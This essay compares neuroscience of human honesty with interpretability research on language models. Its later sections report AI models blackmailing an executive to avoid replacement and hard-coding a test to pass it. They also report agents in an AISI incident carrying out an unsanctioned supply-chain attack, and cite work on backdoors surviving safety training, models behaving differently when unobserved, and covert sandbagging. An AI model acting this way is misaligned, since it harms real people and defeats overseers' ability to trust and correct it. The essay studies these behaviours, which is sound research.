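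Churchland describes moral pathology as a failure to reach or maintain the "proper" configuration of weights, but he also concedes that words like "proper" and "suitable" get their sense partly from the moral understanding found in common sense and the law. Complete maps of the synapses of an honest shopkeeper and a successful swindler might show that both brains are in excellent working order. Sorting such maps into honest and dishonest ones would require some grasp of what honesty is, and it is a further question whether anyone could state the pattern without moral words. So each person's honesty might be a configuration of weights even if no one could identify what the honest configurations have in common using neuroscience alone. Since Churchland also thinks that no two people have the same profile of skills, his reductions may each apply to only one person.

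Churchland also said that medical intervention alone will never create moral character. He imagined drugs that would give young offenders back a child's ability to learn, but he thought these would be useless without a programme of resocialisation. His reason is practical, since a brain has trillions of connections to set and only long experience can set them well. If a surgeon could copy an honest person's weights into another brain, the theory would allow the recipient to be honest too. The theory therefore treats social life as the way a brain acquires its weights, not as part of what honesty is. Churchland values shared practices, though he disputes MacIntyre's claim that modern societies have let them decay.

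The swindler raises another difficulty, because he needs most of the social skills on Churchland's list. He has to read people's beliefs, anticipate their reactions, and recognise a lie as a lie so that he can make it convincing. Aristotle said that a boaster differs from other people in purpose, not capacity. Churchland refuses to identify character with a set of desires, but he could reply that purposes also depend on synaptic weights, those that link what a person perceives to what the person does. Perceiving that a statement would be a lie leads an honest person to keep quiet and a swindler to say it. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that a study of how people perceive or judge dishonesty covers only the part of honesty that a swindler may share.

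### Damage to the frontal lobes

Churchland's evidence from human brains came mainly from two patients. One of them, known as Boswell, had encephalitis that damaged both temporal lobes. He could not form new lasting memories. When he looked at pictures of violent or threatening scenes, he also missed the negative emotions in people's faces and made up innocent explanations of what was going on. His eyesight was normal, and Churchland counts the case as a failure of moral perception.

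The other patient was EVR, an accountant with a family. When he was 35, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Until then he had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. His IQ still tested at 140 after the operation, but within six months he had lost his job for irresponsibility, and he went on to make a series of ruinous financial decisions. His wife divorced him, and a second marriage soon ended too.

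The neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio explain such cases by the loss of what they call somatic markers, the bodily and emotional reactions that normally accompany the weighing of options. EVR could still reason about what to do, but the thought of a disastrous investment no longer made him uneasy. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported that he could still give good answers to questions about social and moral problems. On Aristotle's account of virtue, he had lost part of his good character, because virtue includes feeling the right things at the right times. Someone might instead say that the damage only masked his good character, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

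EVR's case contains little about honesty, although it is often told as a story about morality. Neurologists in Iowa studied more than 25 patients with frontal damage acquired in adulthood. They observed that these patients do not generally steal or attack people, and tend to be the victims of their own bad decisions.

Damage in infancy seems to be much worse. The same neurologists examined two young adults with prefrontal injuries from before the age of 16 months. A car had run over one, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the other, a man of 23, when he was three months old. Both had grown up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who turned out normally, and both scored normally on tests of memory, language and general intelligence. The woman stole from her family and other children, shoplifted, and lied chronically. The man also stole, and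 he lied frequently, often for no apparent reason. Neither showed remorse. In a standard interview about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, a stage most people leave behind in early adolescence.

In a computerised card game, some choices brought large immediate wins but even larger losses later. Healthy players learn to avoid these choices, and their skin starts to show a slight stress response when they consider one. The two patients kept making the bad choices and never developed this response, although their skin reacted normally to a sudden loud noise. Patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood also do badly at this game, so a failure to anticipate punishment cannot by itself explain why only the early cases became habitual liars. The neurologists suggest that people injured as adults have already spent decades learning how to behave, while people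 injured as infants may never learn.

This is better evidence about honesty than EVR provides, though it comes from only two people. The siblings make it less likely that upbringing was the cause. But the injuries also affected friendships, work, spending, parenting and, in the man's case, hygiene and diet. The intervention test requires a change in honesty that leaves most other things as they were, and here little besides intelligence and memory was spared. The damaged regions may be necessary for learning from other people's reactions in general, and honesty may be one of many things that depend on such learning. If so, the injuries don't show that honesty is located in those regions, just as the trouble a child born deaf has learning to speak doesn't show that a command of English is located in the ears.

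Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found a similar difference between early and late damage in simple hypothetical cases. Patients with early ventromedial damage were more likely than comparison participants to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients with adult damage rejected such acts as often as healthy people did. People with psychopathy answered like the early-damage group, but the University of Iowa noted when announcing the study that the typical psychopath does not have the same brain damage. If so, two different brain conditions can underlie the same self-serving judgements. Reducing dishonesty to one particular kind of damage would then fail for the reason Putnam gave about pain, even within a single species.

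### Judging dilemmas

Studies of moral judgement have relied heavily on dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Psychologists call approving of the harm a "utilitarian" judgement and rejecting it a "deontological" one, whatever moral theory the person holds. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave dilemmas to six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients who had damage elsewhere. The six were more willing than the others to approve of harms such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill a group of hidden villagers. In easier cases, such as killing an unpleasant boss, they rejected the harm like everyone else.

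The result supports the view that emotion helps to cause some moral judgements. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas are less likely to approve of the harm, while patients with ventromedial damage approve of it without producing the response first. But people's moral outlook does not depend on this region alone. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of the utilitarian options significantly less often than healthy people did and had stronger skin responses. Damage to the two regions thus moves judgements in opposite directions, as one would expect if the judgements depend on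 a network. Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, concludes from the wider literature that the brain has no single "moral center".

It is hard to infer character from these judgements. The IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, reported that Damasio and his colleagues warned against using their results to predict how people would act in real situations. EVR's case also supports caution, since his answers were much better than his conduct. People with quite different characters can also reach the same verdict. Someone who approves of smothering the baby may have thought hard and reluctantly about it, or may not be much troubled by it. In the imaging study *Cold or calculating?*, a tendency towards utilitarian judgements was associated with both "psychoticism", a trait that includes low concern for others, and "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought. Only psychoticism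 was associated with lower activity in a region linked to empathy and guilt.

Joshua Greene has used research on moral dilemmas to draw conclusions about ethics itself. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned two groups of nine people, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when a dilemma involved harming someone directly, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Greene came to argue that people who refuse to push are largely following an automatic reaction to harm at close quarters, and that this is a reason to distrust the refusal. Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this argument does not depend on the brain scans. He argued that if closeness is morally irrelevant, a judgement that responds to it is suspect whichever part of the brain produces it, and that only moral reflection can establish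 that closeness is irrelevant. Greene replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that he does not try to derive norms from science alone. In his view, experiments reveal what people's judgements respond to, such as whether the agent uses muscular force, and many people who learn this will already agree that it should not matter. Berker seems right that the argument needs a moral premise, and Greene seems right that people often need an experiment to discover what influences their judgements. But most of the useful experiments study behaviour, and their usefulness does not depend on brain scans.

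### Reading judgements from brain scans

Early imaging studies were small. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* lists several with between 8 and 16 participants. Researchers mostly looked for regions that were more active, on average, during moral judgements than during some other task. More recent studies use pattern recognition, in which a computer program learns to predict a judgement from activity across the whole brain. This is closer to Churchland's theory, since he expected moral categories to correspond to patterns over many neurons rather than to the overall activity of one region. But the match is only approximate, because a scanner measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue, each containing a great many neurons.

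For *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. Compared with breaches of convention, moral violations of all kinds engaged regions that people also use to think about other minds. Yet a program could identify from the scans which category of violation a person was judging, and UC Santa Barbara reported that liberals and conservatives differed in how they evaluated a given issue. This is roughly what Churchland's picture would predict, with one broad moral region of the space containing separate areas that depend partly on what each person has learned. Other researchers compared judgements about harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, and found such different networks that they doubted whether moral judgement is a single thing. In their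 study, judgements about dishonesty relied on regions for thinking about other people's minds, which makes sense because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed.

Some of the same researchers then tried to predict how wrong a person thinks an act is. In *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues trained a program on brain scans of 64 people at a university in California who had rated acts from 1 to 4. The program learned how much weight to give each small part of the brain when predicting a rating. They tested it on 30 more people at the same university, 27 at Duke University and 30 in Amsterdam.

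In the original group, the program's predictions correlated at 0.78 with ratings it had not been trained on. In the new groups the correlations were 0.60, 0.49 and 0.42. The last figure is from Amsterdam, where the predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in the ratings (0.42 squared). Correlations within each person were higher, averaging 0.8 or more in every group. The program is therefore good at ranking one person's judgements, but the same signal can go with a rating of 2 in one person and 3 in another. Some of this may be due to differences between scanners or in how people use a four-point scale. People's brains may also represent wrongness somewhat differently, as Churchland would expect.

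The pattern is not just a sign of unpleasant feelings. When Hopp and colleagues applied it to scans of people looking at upsetting pictures, its correlation with how bad they felt was only 0.04. An existing pattern for negative emotion did predict wrongness to some extent, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.46. The results were weaker for the fairness cases, which are the closest to honesty because many of them describe cheating. The pattern's average response to these cases matched their average rating well in the original California group and at Duke, but in the other two groups the correlations were 0.28 and 0.04, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures are imprecise because there were few fairness cases, but nobody could use the pattern to detect that a person finds one act of cheating worse than another.

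Even a perfect version of this program would detect only that someone sees an act as wrong, and the swindler sees that too. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, another imaging study, gets a little closer to stable differences between people. Its participants decided how to distribute harm. Those who had similar standards for what was acceptable for a single recipient also had similar patterns of brain activity in response to harm to that recipient, whatever they decided in the particular case. A search for dispositions should look for patterns like these, which go with a person's general standard and not just with a particular choice.

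### Attachment and oxytocin

Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland's wife and frequent co-author, asks why people care about treating others well. In *Braintrust* (2011) she suggests that morality grew out of attachment. All animals have brain circuits that make them look after themselves. In mammals, evolution modified these circuits to extend this care to helpless offspring, so that a mother feels distress when her young are in danger and comfort when they are safe. In some species the care also extends to mates, relatives and friends. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, is central to her account because it promotes attachment and reduces fear of others. She argues that human morality also requires other capacities, including the ability to understand other minds, solve social problems and learn local practices.

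Some of the best early evidence came from voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which montane voles usually don't, and they have more oxytocin receptors in a brain area involved in reward. When researchers blocked those receptors with drugs, female prairie voles did not form a preference for their partners. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and her colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs and raised young. Attachment therefore does not require this receptor, though it may still matter for pairing in normal voles, because other chemical systems may compensate when the receptors are missing from birth.

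The evidence in humans is weaker. Michael Kosfeld and his colleagues reported in 2005 that a nasal spray of oxytocin made men more trusting with money. In the game, an investor could hand over some or all of his money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return as much or as little as he liked. Of the 29 investors who had taken oxytocin, 13 handed over everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken a placebo. Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. In 2020, a replication by Carolyn Declerck and her colleagues, with 677 participants and a plan registered in advance, found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust.

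This weakens the popular idea of oxytocin as a trust drug more than it weakens Patricia Churchland's hypothesis, which is about how caring evolved and does not depend on how students respond to an oxytocin nasal spray. But the hypothesis now has less direct support in humans than it seemed to have in 2011. Attachment also doesn't reliably make people honest. Most people know someone who would never lie to a friend but would happily lie for one. In *Oxytocin promotes group-serving dishonesty* (2014), Shaul Shalvi and Carsten De Dreu had 60 people predict coin tosses and report their own success. Those who had taken oxytocin lied more than the placebo group when the winnings went to their team, but not when the winnings were only for themselves. The study was small, and its field has a poor record of replication.

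### Honest and dishonest choices

Coin tosses have also let researchers scan people while they decide whether to cheat. In a 2009 experiment by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton, 35 people tried to predict the outcomes of computerised coin tosses for money. On some trials they recorded their predictions beforehand, and on others they only said afterwards whether they had been right, which allowed them to cheat. The researchers could not tell which reports were lies, but a person who claims to be right 80 or 90 per cent of the time has almost certainly lied.

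Greene and Paxton wanted to know whether honest people resist temptation or don't feel it. Participants who appeared honest showed no extra activity in the brain's control regions when they passed up a chance to cheat. Dishonest participants showed extra activity there even when they reported a loss instead of cheating. This difference resembles Hursthouse's contrast between returning a lost purse readily and returning it after a struggle. But finding no extra activity in a small imaging study is weak evidence that honest people feel no temptation, and the same regions are active in many kinds of difficult decision.

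Abe and Greene (2014) found a possible source of the temptation. They measured how strongly the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, responded when people expected money in a separate task that did not involve honesty. People with stronger responses cheated more on the coin tosses. Because the response predicted conduct in a different task, it could be evidence of a lasting trait, but that trait may be a liking for money. Someone with a strong response could still be scrupulously honest, and people who respond weakly might lie readily for reasons other than money.

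Activity in control regions can accompany either honesty or cheating, depending on the person. Sebastian Speer and his colleagues (2020) scanned 40 people who were looking for differences between pairs of pictures and could earn money by claiming to have found more than there were. The experimenters knew how many differences each pair contained, so they could identify individual lies. More activity in control regions went with honest answers in people who cheated often, but with cheating in people who were usually honest. Control seems to help people depart from their usual behavior. Activity in these regions alone therefore cannot show whether someone is about to lie. An observer would also need to know how honest that person generally is, which is what the scan was supposed to reveal.

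An honest disposition should show up over many choices, and some recent studies look at series of choices as well as single decisions. In *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions with mouse tracking*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly in a task that involved dishonesty and reward, and recorded the path of the computer mouse. A path that bends towards the rejected option is a sign of conflict. Activity in the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain, tracked this measure of conflict and increased over time. However, the experiment used only one task, while an honest person is also honest in other situations, such as when dealing with friends, tax forms and miscounted bills.

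Researchers have also changed how much people cheat. In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Michel Maréchal and his colleagues (2017) passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the control regions, while participants rolled dice and reported the results for money. The current greatly reduced cheating, which was common without effective stimulation. Participants' views about whether cheating was wrong, their mood and their willingness to take risks did not explain the change. In a second experiment, with 156 people, the current reduced cheating when the cheater would keep the money but not when it would go to someone else.

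This is the most direct intervention on honesty so far, and its effects are more selective than those of any brain injury. Rueda says that brain stimulation and some common drugs can modify moral behaviour, which seems fair for dice games. But an honest person also declines to lie for other people's benefit, and the stimulation didn't affect that kind of lying. It may have made the money easier to resist for a while, which helps someone who is tempted, but a thoroughly honest person perhaps doesn't need that help. Nobody has shown that such a change lasts or carries over from dice games to a difficult conversation with a friend. So far, brain research has found states that affect how often people cheat and others that partly predict it, but none that is present in honest people generally and absent in everyone else.

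## Looking for moral dispositions inside AI models

Researchers can test a language model in ways they cannot test a person. They can record its activations exactly, change them while it runs, and repeat the same temptation hundreds of times on a model that has no memory of earlier attempts. Several groups have used these methods to search models for traits such as altruism or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They have found states that strongly affect what a model does, but it is less clear that any of these states is a moral disposition.

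### Finding a direction and steering with it

Most of these studies look for a direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025), including sycophancy and a trait they called "evil". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps. Researchers write some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and collect the model's answers to the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researchers keep only the clear cases. For each of these they record the activation at one layer, averaged over the words of the answer. The direction is the difference between two averages:

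> v = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ is the mean activation for answers with the trait and m₀ is the mean for answers without it. To test the direction, researchers add some multiple of it to the activation h while the model writes:

> h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers away from the trait. The researchers then score the steered model's answers to questions they did not use to find v.

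Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two honest answers about a miscounted bill have activations (0.9, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.8), and two dishonest answers have (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). The averages are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2), so v = (0.6, 0.4). Now the model starts on a new question with the activation (0.3, 0.5). To read how far this lies along v, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

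> 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.38

The honest average has a reading of 0.72 and the dishonest average 0.20, so the new activation is closer to the dishonest one. Steering with α = 0.5 gives

> h′ = (0.3, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.7)

which has a reading of 0.64, closer to the honest average. Only an experiment can show whether the answer also becomes more honest, because later layers still have to turn the activation into words.

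The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the honest answers were also longer, and the second number mostly reflected length, v would partly be a direction for long answers. One remedy is to measure how activations vary on text unrelated to the trait and remove that variation from v. If activations on that text varied only in the second number, this would leave v = (0.6, 0).

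### What steering changes

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. They then had the model play games involving money. In the simplest one, it receives $100 and chooses how much to give to another player, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when steered along the altruism direction at a strength of α = 3. Since Sun and Zhang did not use the games to find the direction, this result suggests that the direction affects more than how the model writes about charity.

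Categories of moral concern have directions too. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used about 200 short scenarios per category to find a direction for each one in 14 models. In 68 of the 70 model-category pairs, adding the direction raised the model's score for that concern on a moral questionnaire and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to α. The directions also helped to sort Reddit posts that people had labelled by category. Even in models not trained as assistants, each direction ranked a post with the right label above a post without it more than 55% of the time, a threshold only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The separation was much clearer for some models and categories than for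 others.

These results fit Churchland's view that a trained network represents different kinds of moral situation in different regions of a space. But finding a direction for fairness shows only that the model distinguishes, for example, scenarios about cheating from scenarios about disloyalty. A swindler can make the same distinction without being disposed to act fairly. The questionnaire also records what a model endorses, not what it would do.

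*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to conduct by looking for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main ways in which activations vary on neutral text. These vectors respond to more than emotional language. For instance, when a user mentions having taken Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though only the number in the message changes.

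The researchers then steered the model in two situations that put it under pressure, adding a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation. In the first, the model is an email assistant at a company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It can blackmail him or leave the matter alone. In the second, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. It can report that the time limit is unrealistic or cheat with a program that exploits a pattern in the test lists and would fail on other lists.

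| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the study, notes that the blackmail tests used an earlier, unreleased version of the model, and that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. Some of the other vectors had more complicated effects. Slight steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to threaten to reveal. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from it made the model harsh.

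Researchers can therefore make a model cheat every time, or never, without changing anything that represents honesty. Similarly, relieving a person's desperation removes a temptation to cheat but doesn't make the person honest, because honest people don't cheat even when they are desperate. To find honesty in the programming task, researchers would have to hold the "desperate" activation fixed and look for what distinguishes the runs in which the model cheats from those in which it reports that the time limit is unrealistic.

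### Where the directions come from

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, and later learns to behave as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish copies of the unfinished model. These copies can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue descriptions of a character, such as Alex, who means harm and finds his neighbour's wallet. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour took much longer to develop than evil. The earliest directions pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones, but adding them to the finished assistant still brought out the traits.

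An assistant trained to be harmless still has a direction for evil, which it acquired by learning to predict what people write. This direction is no more a sign of bad character than a novelist's ability to write convincing villains. An honest model would differ from a dishonest one in how readily ordinary situations activate such a direction, which depends on the weights. In OLMo-3, the training stage that taught the model which of two answers is preferable most weakened the effect of steering towards evil or sycophancy.

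Training on a narrow task can also change a model's character broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found that narrow training can improve behavior broadly too. They began with a version of the model Mistral-7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to one type of harmful request, either for harassment or for help with illegal acts. In tests that covered many other types, even the copy that improved least gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often.

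Del Pinal and colleagues wrote several versions of the good answers, each following the principles of a different ethical theory. Copies of the model trained on consequentialist answers came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones, and copies trained on Kantian answers did the opposite. A fourth set of principles, under which the model should be subordinate to humans, had a less consistent effect.

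Both studies count against the most sceptical view of traits in models, on which honesty about code and honesty about money, for example, are unrelated habits. If that view were right, training a model on one should not change the other. A popular explanation is that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, and later training selects one of them. Even if this is true, the model may have no character of its own, because an actor who switches roles also changes many habits at once. Del Pinal and colleagues measured which requests their models refused and which statements the models endorsed, so it remains unclear how the models would behave under temptation.

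### Why a direction may not be the disposition

Sun and Zhang found that subtracting the altruism direction made Qwen only slightly less generous down to α = −2. With stronger steering away from altruism, it began to offer more money again in two of the games. If the direction measured how altruistic a model is, subtracting it should have made Qwen selfish. Chen and colleagues had also found that steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it. Selfishness may have its own direction, and if so, dishonesty might also have a direction that is not simply the opposite of honesty's. Large values of α also damage the model. At the extremes, Qwen's stated reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

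Quite different directions can also have the same effect. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to reduce sycophancy in two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They made one direction for the purpose, from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They took others from a public library of roles, including Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which its makers had not designed with sycophancy in mind. In each test question a user gives an opinion on a philosophical issue and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches the opinion. The measure of sycophancy was

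> s = log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. On average, the three roles lowered s by 68% as much as the purpose-built direction did in Gemma, and by 98% as much in Qwen. Yet they were nearly perpendicular to that direction. In the two-number example, (0.4, −0.6) is perpendicular to v = (0.6, 0.4), so adding it would leave the honesty reading at that layer exactly where it was. It could still change the answer, because later layers respond to the whole activation.

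If several unrelated directions reduce sycophancy about equally well, it is hard to see why any one of them should be the model's sycophancy. In Qwen, random directions of the same strength also lowered s, by 0.76 on average. Their effects varied widely, and the three roles exceeded that average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Part of the roles' effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction. Qwen initially chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 84% of the time, so a disturbance had more room to lower that figure than to raise it. In Gemma, random directions had almost no effect, and the roles clearly reduced sycophancy more.

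Reading a direction is weaker evidence than steering with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the emotion study using static word vectors, which assign each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Averaging these numbers over a text was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and when the text never named the emotion. One of Anthropic's stories for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, doesn't contain the word but has many of the words that usually appear near it. An honesty detector might likewise respond to phrases such as "to be frank", which liars also use. The Tylenol result and the effects of steering are harder to explain this way.

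### What models judge and what they do

Sun and Zhang found that steering can change a model's words more than its conduct. In one game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. Strong steering towards altruism tripled the altruism score of the model's answers but raised the payment by only half. When the other player had betrayed the model in an earlier round, steering towards forgiveness made the model write warmly about rebuilding trust but send less money. These results come from one small model, and another AI model scored its answers.

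Much more capable models have acted against people outside any game. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

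In another case described by Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Even if it really had misread its situation, that might not excuse it, because an honest person takes some care to check whether a convenient belief is true. A model that condemned attacks on real people could still carry one out if it readily concluded that nobody real was involved.

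A gap between judgement and conduct can also be less dramatic. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a task might secretly do it badly instead of openly refusing. A person who did this would have scruples but still be dishonest. The state that explains a model's moral judgements may not be the one that explains what it does, as with EVR, the accountant whose answers were better than his conduct.

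### Four standards for a representation

In *Standards for belief representations in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating a model's internal state as a genuine representation. They developed the conditions for beliefs, and Zare applies them to emotions. With some adjustment, the conditions also work for honesty.

The accuracy condition requires readings of the state to be correct in cases where the model should be correct. A reading of honesty would have to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, which is different from separating true answers from false ones. A model that gives a wrong date is mistaken rather than dishonest when it represents that date as correct, and it is attempting to deceive if it gives the right date while representing it as wrong. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what the model represented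 as true.

Coherence requires, among other things, that the reading stay the same when only the wording changes. If a model knows the answer, "I don't know" and "I have no idea" should count as equally dishonest. Uniformity requires that one method of reading work across subjects, such as bills, compliments and tax forms. The first three conditions make the tracking test more precise.

The last condition, use, is stricter than the intervention test because it requires the state to play its characteristic role in producing the model's output. For honesty, this role would include noticing that a statement would deceive and treating that as a reason not to make it. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that earlier searches failed because they aimed at one condition at a time. For example, a detector trained only for accuracy may detect something that merely coincides with truth in a tidy set of examples.

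Zare finds that emotion vectors best meet the criterion of use, because steering with them changes conduct. This shows that they have effects, but not that they do everything an emotion does. They only partly meet the criterion of coherence, because similar emotions have similar vectors but nobody has systematically tested whether the readings stay the same when the text is reworded. Zare considers uniformity unproven. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because an emotion can only be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation, and deciding which requires a moral judgement.

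The evidence from steering towards altruism is also strongest on use, and the effects in several games are slight evidence of uniformity. But the random directions in Qwen show that even the evidence for use must be interpreted carefully. An added vector may change a model's behaviour by disrupting a process that does not normally involve it, much as a loud noise can change what a person says.

### The facsimile problem

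In a 2026 *Nature* paper on moral competence, researchers at Google DeepMind described the facsimile problem. A model may give a morally appropriate answer because it has identified the considerations that matter, or because it has reproduced the sort of answer found in its training text. Suppose a model advises a homeowner to tell a buyer about a leaking roof. A tester could change the case so that the buyer has already inspected the roof and plans to demolish the house. A model that had identified why the leak mattered should no longer insist on telling the buyer, whereas a facsimile, which only reproduces familiar answers, might still recommend full disclosure. A few such variations would expose a crude facsimile, but a good enough one could pass every case a tester thought of.

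Passing a test also proves little if the model behaves differently outside it. Zare cites two studies from 2024. In one, harmful behaviour that researchers had planted in models survived safety training, and training against the behaviour could teach a model to hide it. In the other, a model complied with its training goal when it inferred that it was being observed, and behaved differently when it inferred that it was not.

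Internal evidence lets researchers check what an answer depends on. If they could find and change the state that represents what the buyer knows, without changing the question, a model that recommends disclosure for the right reason should change its advice. Internal evidence can also reveal causes that don't show in the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate", it often cheated while its reasoning read as calm and methodical.

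But an imitation can have internal causes too. Zare concedes that human writing already contains the relations among emotions, so a model could inherit them by learning to predict text. Steering would still work because the model uses its representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character does next. In the same way, a model could contain a detailed, steerable representation of how honest people behave without being honest itself.

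### From functional emotion to character

Zare accepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has functional emotions but denies that they amount to character. In Zare's view, character also requires something like a body to regulate, a history that accumulates, and an integrated self-model that ties this history to lasting values. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) is more doubtful even about the emotions, because the model's emotion vectors change its output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

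A body gives an agent stakes of its own. The body doesn't have to be biological, so a robot with a battery could qualify. A model can ignore or contradict a statement that its battery is low, but it stops running when the battery is flat. Zare suggests giving a software agent a real limit on computing time and seeing whether, as the time runs out, it reorganises its plans in a way that a mere description of the limit would not produce.

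Stakes of this kind matter more for courage than for honesty. A rich person with nothing to gain from lying can still be honest, and the interests at stake in an honest answer are often the listener's. So a being without needs may still have a use for honesty, even though Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine the gods making contracts and returning deposits. Patients who lost their bodily reactions to risky choices through brain injuries in adulthood did not generally become thieves, but the two who were injured as infants became habitual liars. Perhaps people need such reactions to learn honesty but not to keep it, and a model might learn it in some other way.

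Zare argues that continuity matters because an agent without an accumulated history can respond well in the moment but cannot become trustworthy, or corrupt, through what happens to it. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activations, although the model can infer its character's current emotion from earlier parts of the conversation. Zare doesn't think a log of past conversations would be enough, because an agent might look up an event that never changed its values. A better test would be whether past dealings still affect the agent's choices when it has no access to the log.

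This may be a better explanation of how honesty develops than of what honesty is. An honest person does not become less honest by losing the ability to form new memories. Similarly, a model's weights carry the effects of its training from one conversation to the next, whether or not the model can remember the training. Honesty does require some access to the past, since nobody can keep a promise or correct yesterday's mistake without knowing about it. But a log might provide enough access, just as many honest people rely on a diary.

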